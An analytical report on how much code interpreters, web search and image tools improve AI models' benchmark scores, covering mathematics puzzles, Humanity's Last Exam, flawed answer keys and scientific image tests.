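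The average gain is 28 points for the six models that Pati and colleagues count as frontier models, and about 20 points for all twelve. They kept only problems that at least one of those six had failed, which probably makes the gains larger.

Sonnet 4.6's 52-point gain is the most striking result but the least useful for judging reasoning models, because Sonnet ran with its thinking turned off. Without tools, it was right about whether a solution existed on 72% of the problems, only slightly better than the 69% it would have scored by always saying yes. It usually said yes and then proposed a solution that broke one of the conditions. Python did the searching that the model would otherwise have had to do in its thinking. Pati and colleagues conclude that tools and thinking can partly replace each other.

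A limit on output also made some of the gains larger. The models had a cap of 16,384 tokens, but it didn't restrict them all equally. Qwen3.6 Plus, for example, wrote about 52,000 tokens per problem without tools. Opus 4.7 hit the cap on 128 of the 329 problems without tools and on only four with them. GPT-5.5 hit it on 55 without tools and on ten with them, a drop of 45, and answered 46 more problems correctly. These may not be the same problems, but Python probably helped GPT-5.5 mainly by letting it finish. With a much higher cap, it might have solved many of them without tools.

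Python cut GPT-5.5's average time per problem from 175 seconds to 91 and its average cost from $0.28 to $0.15. It raised Sonnet 4.6's average cost from $0.07 to $0.17, because Sonnet 4.6 had done so little work without it.

Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, seems to have gained 23 points with Python, but almost all of the gain came from answering more often that no solution exists. That answer gets full credit when it is correct, even without a proof, and giving it every time would score 30.7%. With Python, Llama was right on 96% of the problems without a solution and on 4% of those with one.

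Gains on these problems also depend on how many rounds of tool calls the harness allows. Pati and colleagues rescored the eight-round runs, counting only answers reached within four rounds. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 70.5% to 33.7%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 80.9% to 63.2%, which is below its score with no tools. This method is harsh because the models didn't know they had a limit. A model that knew it had four rounds could have skipped some experiments or answered directly.

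### Where Python adds almost nothing

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) tested whether a Python interpreter helps models solve engineering problems, which involve plenty of arithmetic. One example is calculating the volume of a chemical reactor. Engineering experts wrote 150 problem templates, and a program fills in new numbers each time. The researchers gave two models 450 of these problems with and without Python, and neither model's score for final answers changed by more than 5 points.

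Claude Sonnet 5 called Python on two thirds of the problems, but it scored 98.7% without tools on the full set of 2,250 problems, so tools could have added at most 1.3 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.8% without tools.

Python hardly changed GPT-5.4 mini's score, which is harder to explain. At its default setting, which the Python experiment used, the model scored about 85% on the full set. Three engineering experts read a sample of its wrong answers and attributed most of them to calculation slips, which Python should prevent. With Python, its correct answers did contain fewer arithmetic slips. Raising its reasoning effort to medium added almost 12 points to its score.

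Gull and colleagues point out that the models chose when to call Python, so the results don't show what GPT-5.4 mini would score if it had to run every calculation in Python. When a model is confident in a wrong sum, it may not use Python to check it.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 also show little benefit from tools on harder mathematics. On ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, tools gave it just one more correct answer. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 solved all six problems of a 2026 mathematics olympiad without tools, so tools could not have raised that score.

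### What separates large gains from small ones

Some gains are small because the models already scored high without tools. This fully explains the small gains on the olympiad and mostly explains Claude Sonnet 5's on engineering problems. It can't explain ArXivMath, where Opus 5 gained half a point out of a possible 9.

The kind of difficulty matters more. Python helps greatly when a problem, such as a Costas array or a Sudoku, can be described in a few lines of code but takes thousands of steps to solve. In an olympiad problem, the hard part is usually finding an argument that covers every case. A program can test the first million numbers, which may suggest a pattern or rule one out, but the model still has to prove that the pattern always holds. The remaining errors on ArXivMath are probably of this kind too, though the total scores aren't enough to confirm it. Opus 5 is also newer than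 any model in MathConstraint, so some of the difference may come from the model.

Tools also add less when a model can do more of the mechanical work in its own thinking. GPT-5 with maximal thinking, for example, gained almost nothing from a calculator on Kreitner and colleagues' multiplications. A strong reasoning model may not need a tool on a test with short sums or small puzzles, even when the problems are ideal for one.

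Pati and colleagues also used the same generator to make an easier set of 266 problems, most of them smaller puzzles. On this set, Python raised GPT-5.5's score by 4 points, from 87.6% to 91.7%, compared with 14 points on the harder set. Sonnet 4.6 gained 15 points on the easier set and 52 on the harder one. The models and tools were the same for both sets, but the easier problems required less searching.

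For this reason, the gain from Python on a fixed test can shrink as models improve, even if Python is no less useful. GPT-5.5 needed little help from Python on the small puzzles, but the gain was three times as large on the larger ones.

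## What does web search add on expert exam questions?

Search and code together added between 5 and 14 points to the scores of the leading mid-2026 models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the best-known exam of expert questions. Such exams are a fairer test of search than BeyondBench, since a model may miss a question only because it doesn't know a published fact. Search added almost nothing on BeyondBench because the web has no information about a newly generated Sudoku.

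### An exam meant to resist search

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, released HLE in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues described it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and Nature published a later version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short, exact answer.

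One question is how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires listing all the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. A search might find the tendon count in an anatomy paper. It might also find the pronunciation research, but the model would still have to apply it to the verse. For many of the mathematics questions, search can supply a definition or a useful theorem but not the answer.

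The organisers filtered the questions in three stages:

1. Contributors tried their questions on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed.
2. Reviewers with graduate degrees worked on the questions with their authors, and the organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final set. This left 2,700 public questions and a private set for detecting models that have merely learned the public ones.
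3. After the release, the organisers removed errors that the public had reported and questions that were easy to search for. They finalised the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025.

The last stage matters most for measuring what search adds. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), the organisers looked for questions that a model got right with search and wrong without it, checked them by hand, and removed any whose answer was easy to find on the web. This removed some of the questions on which search helped most, so a gain on HLE probably understates how much search helps with expert questions in general.

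But they used search systems from early 2025, versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar. By November that year, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, according to TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking with 44.9 achievement on HLE* (2025). A model that can follow references through a dozen papers may answer questions that a quick search can't.

About 14% of HLE's 2,500 questions (342) include an image. If tools helped equally on questions with and without images, the image questions would account for 1.2 points of Claude Opus 5's 8.4-point gain. For image questions to account for the whole gain, tools would have to turn a net 210 of the 342 answers from wrong to right. Most of a gain on HLE therefore doesn't come from reading images better, even when the model can use code to crop them.

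### From 3% to 74%

Scores without tools started near zero, partly because the organisers had rejected questions that models could answer. On the final version of the exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. By July 2025, o3 had reached 20.3%, xAI's Grok 4 25.4% and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model that spends longer thinking, 34.8%, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a score of 48.4%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) lists that as the highest score on record in February 2026. Claude Mythos 5 reached 59.0% in June.

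On Humanity's Last Exam, models with tools have usually reached a given score months before models without them. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6% in February 2025 with a browser and Python, when the best models without tools were well below 20%. Models without tools passed that score about five months later. Grok 4 Heavy reached 44.4% with tools that July, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 58.7% in March 2026, according to AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Models without tools took about seven months to pass Grok's score and three to pass GPT-5.4 Pro's.

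The newest scores with tools are higher. Moonshot reported 70.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's leaderboard *HLE With Tools*, and Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra scored only 57.2% with tools, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, although it got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Being very good at mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee a high score on HLE, even though mathematics is its largest subject.

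### Is the gain from tools shrinking?

Most of the pairs below come from the trade magazine R&D World, which collected them from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, and from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which compares that model with its rivals. The figures for the two open models of February 2026 come from *Reasoning & General on HLE*, on the results site Wizwand. AI Stats and There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* list Anthropic's own scores for Claude Opus 4.7. The models are in rough order of release.

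| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Tool gain (points) | Errors removed (%) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 4.6 | 6 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 | 20.3 | 30 | Wizwand |
| GLM-5 | 30.5 | 50.4 | 19.9 | 29 | Wizwand |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 7.8 | 15 | There's An AI For That, AI Stats |
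| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16 | R&D World |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13 | R&D World |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 | 17 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 | 21 | Moonshot AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 58.0 | 13.5 | 24 | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 | 22 | Moonshot AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 | 19 | Anthropic |

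Among the 2026 models, those that scored higher without tools generally gained less from them. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 started at around 31% and gained about 20 points, while Mythos 5 started at 59.0% and gained 5.5. One likely reason is that a stronger model has already memorised more of what a search would find. Tools also narrow the gap between the highest and lowest scores, from 17.6 points to 12.5, excluding o3 and the two open models of February.

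The gain has not clearly shrunk across successive models from the same developer. Anthropic's Opus models gained 7.8, 8.1 and 8.4 points, and the share of errors removed rose from 15% to 19%. OpenAI's gain rose from 10.8 points for GPT-5.5 to 13.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes are small enough to be chance, since the margin of error on a single gain is two or three points. Only Moonshot's gain fell substantially, from 20.3 points to 12.5 in about five months.

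o3 doesn't fit a story of steady decline either. It had far more errors to remove than any later model in the table, yet it gained only 4.6 points. A model has to know what to search for and recognise the right page, and early reasoning models were probably worse at both. As models improve, they need search less but also use it better, so the gain can move in either direction.

The gain from tools since July 2026 is unclear because the developers have stopped publishing comparable scores with and without them. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Fable 5.2 give only scores with tools. Google DeepMind reports results on a benchmark called HLE-Diamond, where Gemini 4 Neon scores 71.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.9% and GPT-6.2 Sol scores 64.0%. Google doesn't explain how HLE-Diamond differs from HLE or say whether the models had tools, so these scores can't go in the table.

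### Why the rows are not strictly comparable

Fable 5 appears twice in the table because Anthropic and Moonshot published different pairs of scores for it. The gain is 7.4 points by Anthropic's figures and 9.7 by Moonshot's. Combining one score from each company would give a gain of either 6.5 or 10.6 points. Moonshot's figures include answers from the fallback model, which may explain part of the difference.

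Scores without tools can differ even more. Anthropic reported 46.9% for Opus 4.7, but Scale AI's test in May 2026 gave it 36.2%, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. This gap of almost 11 points is larger than what any Claude model in the table gained from tools. Different reasoning-effort settings could produce a gap this large. Subtracting Scale AI's score from Anthropic's score with tools would make Opus 4.7 seem to gain 18.5 points instead of 7.8.

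Such mixing does happen in published tables. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) takes Gemini 3 Pro's HLE score from Scale AI's leaderboard but uses Google's own calculation for Deep Think. Wizwand lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 28.4% without tools and 43.4% with them, but the second score is in a separate column for the full set of questions. The 15-point difference may therefore be partly due to different questions.

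The token budgets with tools also differed, at up to three million tokens for Mythos Preview and one million for Opus 5, but the two models gained about the same.

In the Nature paper, the accuracy of several 2025 models working without tools rose with the length of their output up to about 16,000 tokens and fell beyond that. Models tend to write the most on the questions that are hardest for them, so the fall doesn't show that the extra thinking lowered accuracy.

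### How much of the gain comes from search?

Nearly all of these gains come from runs that combined search with code, including Anthropic's and Google's. Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 lists only "general tools". These gains can't be attributed to search alone, because Python may have contributed to them.

To separate the effects of search and code, a tester needs four runs: no tools, search only, code only, and both. Suppose a model scores 50% with no tools, 56% with search, 53% with code and 58% with both. Search adds 6 points by itself but only 5 to a model that already has code. The gains overlap because some questions can be answered with either tool, such as when a model could look up a known constant or calculate it. Search's contribution is most accurately described as 5 or 6 of the 8 points.

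Srivastava and colleagues tested search and Python separately on their puzzles, but developers rarely do this on HLE, so search's share of the gain can only be estimated roughly from the exam's subjects. With tools, Opus 5 solved just one more of ArXivMath's research-level problems. If tools help as little on HLE's mathematics questions, nearly all of the model's 8.4-point gain on HLE must come from the other 59% of the exam, where the gain would be about 14 points. Much of that would probably come from search, since biology, history and linguistics questions often depend on a published fact. But this estimate could be far off, because some of HLE's mathematics questions may need a long calculation or a little-known theorem.

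A small overall gain from search can also result from larger gains and losses that partly cancel out. A model may find the right paper for one question and a misleading page for the next. Search lowers some models' scores on legal and financial questions.

### When the answer key is wrong

If HLE's answer key is wrong, a model that finds the truth loses the point.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, reviewed HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. It concluded that around 30% of the answers could be wrong, according to Wikipedia, and the exam's makers partly reproduced the finding. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of HLE, so a 30% error rate in those subjects would affect about 5% of the exam.

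One of FutureHouse's examples is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key lists oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. A model that searches the literature will find predictions that oganesson is a reactive solid, which makes it neither noble nor a gas. If the model answers radon instead, the grader marks it wrong.

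Similarly, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions that require several steps of reasoning and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

The way the organisers chose the questions probably made errors more common. They kept questions on which models disagreed with the answer key, and a correct model will disagree with a wrong key. If 3% of the 70,000 submission attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong key, nearly all of those would have passed this first filter and made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that went on to human review. The reviewers should have caught some of them, but they would have started with a pool in which errors were several times as common as in the original submissions.

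### What wrong keys do to the gain

Wrong keys can make search look useless or even harmful. Take an invented set of 100 questions, 15 of them with wrong keys. This is how a model might answer those 15:

| Answer | No tools | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the wrong key | 3 | 1 |
| Is actually correct | 3 | 9 |
| Is wrong in some other way | 9 | 5 |

Search raised the number of correct answers from 3 to 9, which should add 6 points to the score on the 100 questions. But the grader counts only answers that match the key, so the measured score falls by 2 points. The measured gain from search is therefore 8 points too low, about as much as Opus 5 gained from all its tools. This example is deliberately strong, and real errors may distort the result much less. Wrong keys could also make search look better than it is, if search leads the model to the same mistaken source that the question's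 author used.

Wrong answer keys also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the original exam and a corrected version. Average accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been faulty. If those items account for the whole improvement, they make up roughly a quarter of the questions compared.

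If a quarter of the answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 75%. Fable 5.2 already scores 74.2% with tools, and it surely gets some of the sound questions wrong. So either fewer of the keys are wrong, or models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key. A faulty question can still have a usable key, for example if its wording is ambiguous but most readers would guess what the author meant. A model may also have seen the public answers in training or found them online, although developers block websites known to carry them.

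Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. That is hard to reconcile with the physics review, because if 16% of the answer keys are wrong, an expert who is always right would score only 84%.

### Corrected versions of the exam

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups. Outside experts checked each question and its answer, and several models attempted it eight times. In-house reviewers then weighed the evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections for questions that looked fixable, and the reviewers settled on final versions of 1,143. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the remaining 689 questions and their answers were valid.

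Zhai and colleagues could confirm the 668 questions as they stood. The other 1,832 do not all have wrong answers, because some of the faults are in the wording or formatting. The corrected version also contains errors. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) built a mathematics test from HLE and HLE-Verified, and its experts still had to remove questions with faults that included fundamentally incorrect reference answers.

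The Center for AI Safety also maintains its own corrected version, HLE-Rolling, and released an update on 17 September 2026. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, researchers are meant to move to HLE-Rolling once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which faulty questions make further progress impossible to measure. The update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Correcting the answer keys should raise scores relative to HLE, while the harder questions should lower them.

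Even with perfect answer keys, HLE may rank the best models poorly. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed 29 models' answers to the multiple-choice questions without images and found that these questions might not separate the strongest models well. A question's subject also explained little about which models got it right, and they advise against treating scores on separate subjects as measures of separate abilities. A chemistry score that rises with search is therefore weak evidence that the model improved at chemistry in particular.

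Using only the most reliable questions makes the test less precise. *ODSA* (2026), a study of several models working together, removed the questions with images from the 668 confirmed ones and sampled 50 of the remaining 575. At scores near 50%, two independent runs on 50 questions would have to differ by about 20 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With all 575, about 6 points would be enough, and most of the gains in the table are larger than that.

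## What do tools add when the question contains an image?

Only about one in seven questions on Humanity's Last Exam includes an image, so its scores show little about how tools help with images. A model can get an image question wrong despite correct knowledge and reasoning because it misread a small label. With tools, it can crop, enlarge or measure the image to examine it again. On tests built around images, tools have raised scores by between zero and more than 50 points.

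### Why a second look helps

Before a model processes a picture, software converts it into a limited number of tokens, often shrinking it first if it is large. Suppose a figure is 3,000 pixels wide and its axis labels are 16 pixels high. If the software halves the figure's size, the labels become 8 pixels high, and a 3 may look like an 8. Longer thinking doesn't help much, because the model still has only the blurred digit. But if the model can crop a 750-pixel-wide area around the label from the original file, the crop is small enough to need no shrinking, and the digit keeps its full 16 pixels.

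A code interpreter can also measure. To read a bar chart, a program can find the pixel rows of the gridlines for 20 and 30 and of the top of the bar. If these are rows 400, 300 and 342, the bar's value is

$$20 + 10 \times \frac{400 - 342}{400 - 300} = 25.8.$$

A model judging by eye might answer 25, which is accurate enough for some questions but not for others. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, describe the image-processing parts of current models as pattern recognisers, good at identifying what kind of thing a picture shows but poor at reading exact values from it.

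Results on OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins, suggest that a model can score lower when it has to read documents as images. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Databricks, the data company that created the test, supplied the pages as images to Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, and it scored 57.9%. The two companies used different harnesses, so the images may not account for the whole gap.

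### A cropping tool by itself

In February 2026, Anthropic tested two models on three image tests, with and without a simple cropping tool. Both models ran at maximum reasoning effort, and each score is the average of five runs.

FigQA has questions about complex figures from biology papers. CharXiv Reasoning has questions about charts from research papers in eight sciences. Most of these questions take several steps to answer, and Anthropic used 1,000 of them. MMMU-Pro has college-level multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with up to ten options per question. Half of its score comes from a version in which the question is part of the picture.

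| Test | Model | No tools (%) | With cropper (%) | Tool gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | 78.3 | 20.3 | 48 |
| FigQA | Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.6 | 69.4 | 12.8 | 29 |
| CharXiv | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.5 | 77.4 | 8.9 | 28 |
| CharXiv | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.7 | 68.7 | 3.0 | 9 |
| MMMU-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 3.4 | 13 |
| MMMU-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.6 | 73.9 | 3.3 | 11 |

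The cropper helped most on FigQA, where it removed almost half of Opus 4.6's errors. Figures in biology papers often have several panels on one page, so the answer may depend on a tiny label or a faint band. Human experts scored 77% on FigQA. Opus 4.6 scored 19 points lower without the cropper and about a point higher with it. A person can lean closer to the page, so the score with the cropper is probably the fairer comparison.

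On MMMU-Pro, a model may read the image perfectly and still answer wrongly because it lacks the necessary knowledge of economics or anatomy. The cropper can't supply that knowledge, and it added just over 3 points for both models. CharXiv falls in between, because its chart questions require reading several values correctly and then reasoning about them.

On CharXiv, the same cropping tool added 9 points for Opus 4.6 but only 3 for Opus 4.5, although the two models were less than 3 points apart without it. The test's difficulty can't explain this difference, because both models took the same test. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but cropping only helps a model that notices it needs a closer look, picks the right region and reads the result correctly. Opus 4.6 was probably better at one or more of these steps. The two models gained the same amount on MMMU-Pro, where a closer look matters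 less.

### Cropping plus code

In tests published in July and September 2026, Anthropic gave its later models a container as well as a cropping tool for the with-tools runs. The container held the image or document and standard programming libraries, so a model could measure pixels, enhance contrast and run its own programs.

These are the scores without tools and with them:

| Model | Chartography (%) | BenchCAD (overlap, 0 to 1) | GDP.pdf (%) |
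|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0 → 75.0 | 0.277 → 0.521 | 77.5 → 84.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 → 83.0 | 0.366 → 0.821 | 83.4 → 85.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 → 84.2 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 82.7 → 87.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 → 86.2 | 0.437 → 0.843 | 85.4 → 85.1 |

Chartography comes from Surge AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models. It has 100 tasks on specialised charts, such as wind roses, candlestick charts and the survival curves used in medical trials. Experts set an acceptable range for each answer according to how precisely a person can read that type of chart. An estimate made at a glance often falls outside the range, while a measurement like the one for the bar chart should fall inside it. Chartography is therefore close to an ideal test for tools, and Opus 5 gained 53 points with them.

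Models that scored higher without tools gained fewer points from using them, with gains falling from 58 points for Opus 4.8 to 44 for Fable 5.1. But tools removed a similar share of each model's errors, between 70% and 76%.

That may have changed with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools in November, 31 points higher than Fable 5.1 and nearly as high as Opus 4.8 with tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements. Tools could now add at most 26.6 points to Fable 5.2's score, or about 20 if they again removed three quarters of the errors.

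BenchCAD tests whether a model can reconstruct an industrial part from pictures. The model sees the part from several angles and has to write a program that builds the same shape in CadQuery, a Python tool for computer-aided design. The grader divides space into small cubes and compares the volume that the two shapes share with the volume that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{volume in both shapes}}{\text{volume in either shape}}$$

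A perfect copy scores 1. If the part is a cube and the model builds a cube of the same size but half its width to one side, the two shapes share half a cube and together cover one and a half, so the score is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. A shift of a tenth of the width gives 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or 0.82. Opus 5's average score is close to 0.33 without tools and close to 0.82 with them.

The gain probably comes from a different kind of checking, in which the model can use a container to run its program, make a picture of the result, compare it with the original pictures and correct the program. Without a container, it has to predict what its code will build, and a typo that stops the program from running can leave it with no part at all. Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to tools that let the model check its intermediate results visually.

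BenchCAD also shows that a model's score without tools can be a poor predictor of its score with them. Opus 5 and Fable 5 scored only 0.01 apart without tools, but Opus 5 scored 0.146 higher with them.

GDP.pdf, also from Surge AI, has 100 professional documents with tasks such as interpreting a multi-page drug-dosage table or finding a clause deep in a contract. The score is the share of grading conditions that the answers meet. All four models scored between 84.8% and 87.1% with tools and between 77.5% and 85.4% without them. The higher a model scored without tools, the less it gained from them, ranging from a gain of 7.3 points for Opus 4.8 to a loss of 0.3 points for Fable 5.1. With only 100 documents, that loss is almost certainly due to chance.

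This pattern suggests that tools help with a limited set of failures on GDP.pdf, and that newer models no longer have most of these failures. The remaining conditions probably depend on judging which facts matter and combining them correctly. Part of the small gain may also come from access to missing pages, because the no-tools run still cuts short any document over Anthropic's 32-megabyte request limit.

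### When the picture is only part of the problem

Chartography requires a model to read the answer precisely from the picture. Laboratory images usually require interpretation as well. Han and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, tested models on such images with 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Working scientists and doctoral candidates based the questions on spectra, gels, microscope images and other experimental results, some of them unpublished. At least two experts checked each question, and the researchers removed or revised those that a model could answer from the text alone.

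Average accuracy across 28 models fell from 35.5% to 21.0% when the images were removed. The wording of some questions also differed between the two runs, so the images may not account for the whole drop. The models pointed out that the images were missing and declined to answer only 9% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so on 48% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol on 15%.

Eleven of the models also answered all the questions with tools available. Ten had web search and a code interpreter, and Gemini 4 Argon had only search. Each model decided whether to use its tools. The last two columns show how many answers the tools corrected or made wrong, as judged by experts who reviewed the runs.

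| Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Tool gain (points) | Fixed by tools | Broken by tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 56.1 | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 53.8 | 0.1 | 42 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 54.5 | 1.3 | 48 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7 | 52.7 | 4.0 | 101 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2 | 47.0 | 1.9 | 24 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 3.8 | 24 | 8 |
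| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.8 | 47.8 | 6.1 | 84 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.3 | 48.9 | 7.6 | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.6 | 43.5 | 4.9 | 75 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 36.6 | 45.5 | 8.9 | 122 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.9 | 40.8 | 5.9 | 81 | 21 |

Every model scored higher with tools, but the average gain was only 4.1 points, and the three best models gained almost nothing. Opus 5 gained 3.8 points on this test and 53 on Chartography, although it could run code on the images in both.

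The models' mistakes help explain the difference. Han and colleagues sorted 19,595 wrong answers by their main cause, using two AI models to propose labels and experts to review them. For a typical model, about a third of the errors came from imprecise reading of the image, which a crop or a measurement might fix. Another fifth came from relying on prior knowledge over what the image showed. Most of the rest came from inconsistent reasoning or conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and a sharper view of the image does little to prevent these.

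Imprecise reading also caused a smaller share of the strongest models' errors, at 19% for Gemini 4 Argon and 24% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. This may be one reason Astra gained less than GPT-5.5 from the same kinds of tools.

### Which answers did the tools change?

Han and colleagues also investigated why answers changed. They compared each model's answers with and without tools and found 1,831 that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. An AI model read both answers and the record of tool calls, then made an initial judgment about whether a tool had made the difference. Subject experts then checked the original records and revised the explanation where necessary.

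| Change | Tools played a real part | No real part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 708 | 442 | 1,150 |
| Right to wrong | 250 | 431 | 681 |

The experts judged that nearly half of the changes had nothing to do with tools. Of these, 442 were improvements and 431 were losses, about the even split expected by chance. Almost all of the net gain of 469 answers therefore came from changes where a tool mattered. This is good evidence that the average gain is real, even though many individual changes were luck.

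Gemini 4 Argon, which set the record score of 56.1%, answered 58 questions correctly only with search and 45 only without it, a net gain of 13. But the experts attributed just four of the improvements and one of the losses to search. So search may have added about three correct answers, or 0.3 points, to the score, and the other ten could easily be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to explain. Tools fixed 42 of its answers and broke 20, which should have raised its score by 2 points. But among the changes unrelated to tools, 32 were losses and 11 were improvements, which cancelled almost all of the gain. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. Offering tools may have made Astra reason slightly worse even when it didn't rely on them. The review could also have been biased, since the AI model that proposed the explanations had the correct answers and may have credited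 tools too readily when an answer improved.

Search did more of the fixing than image analysis did, even though every question was about experimental evidence. Han and colleagues could assign 706 of the tool-related improvements to a category:

- In 340 cases, the model found a fact that it needed.
- In 263, it used code to analyse the image.
- In 74, it used search to confirm what it had already worked out.
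- In 29, it used code for a calculation.

They sorted 247 of the losses in the same way:

- In 118 cases, the model gave information from a tool the wrong weight. It might, for example, find a paper that reports a protein's usual size and trust it over the size shown in the question's own image.
- In 62, it chose an unsuitable step, such as an image-processing method that didn't fit the picture.
- In 41, it made an error in its code or misread what the tool returned.
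- In 26, it went on using tools for too long, repeating itself or failing to settle on an answer.

Some of the gains in the table of scores may be too large because the runs with and without tools didn't always match. For the expert review, the researchers used a second set of no-tools runs for some models. Compared with that set, Qwen3.8 Flash gained 79 correct answers with tools instead of 99, or 7.1 points instead of 8.9. The researchers also couldn't confirm that GPT-5.5 used the same reasoning effort in both runs. Its no-tools score counts 461 correct answers, but another file has 477, which would reduce the gain from 7.6 points to 6.2.

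### Protein spot 22

Tools can lead to a right or a wrong reading of the same image, as one task in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) shows. *VIALS-AA* includes step-by-step records of models answering questions about scientific images. In this task, the model has to find protein spot 22 in an image of a gel and estimate the protein's weight from the vertical axis.

Biologists use an electric field to pull proteins through a gel. Lighter proteins travel further, so biologists can estimate a protein's weight in kilodaltons (kDa) by comparing its position with a "ladder" of marks for known weights. This image is only 412 by 409 pixels, and spot 22 is faint. The number "22" is printed above the spot, with an arrow pointing down to it. The correct answer is 40–50 kDa.

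GPT-6 Astra took six turns. It checked the image's size, opened the image, made a copy four times as large, opened the copy and answered 40–50 kDa. It didn't measure anything or draw lines on the image. The original had few pixels, and enlarging it added no detail.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns to reach the same answer. It enlarged the gel, cropped the region around the spot, measured the positions of the ladder's marks, drew reference lines and increased the contrast. It then calculated the weight at several heights:

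| Feature | Pixel row | Weight (kDa) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the printed "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 |
| Centre of the spot | 172.0 | 48.7 |
| Lower edge of the spot | 174.0 | 48.1 |

The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the weight changes evenly with distance between two marks on the ladder. From the label to the spot, the weight falls from 53.0 to 48.7 kDa over 13 pixels, or about 0.65% per pixel. The 50 kDa line is therefore near row 168, about four pixels above the centre of the spot and nine below the centre of the label. A model that measures from the label instead of the spot will estimate a weight above 50 kDa instead of below it.

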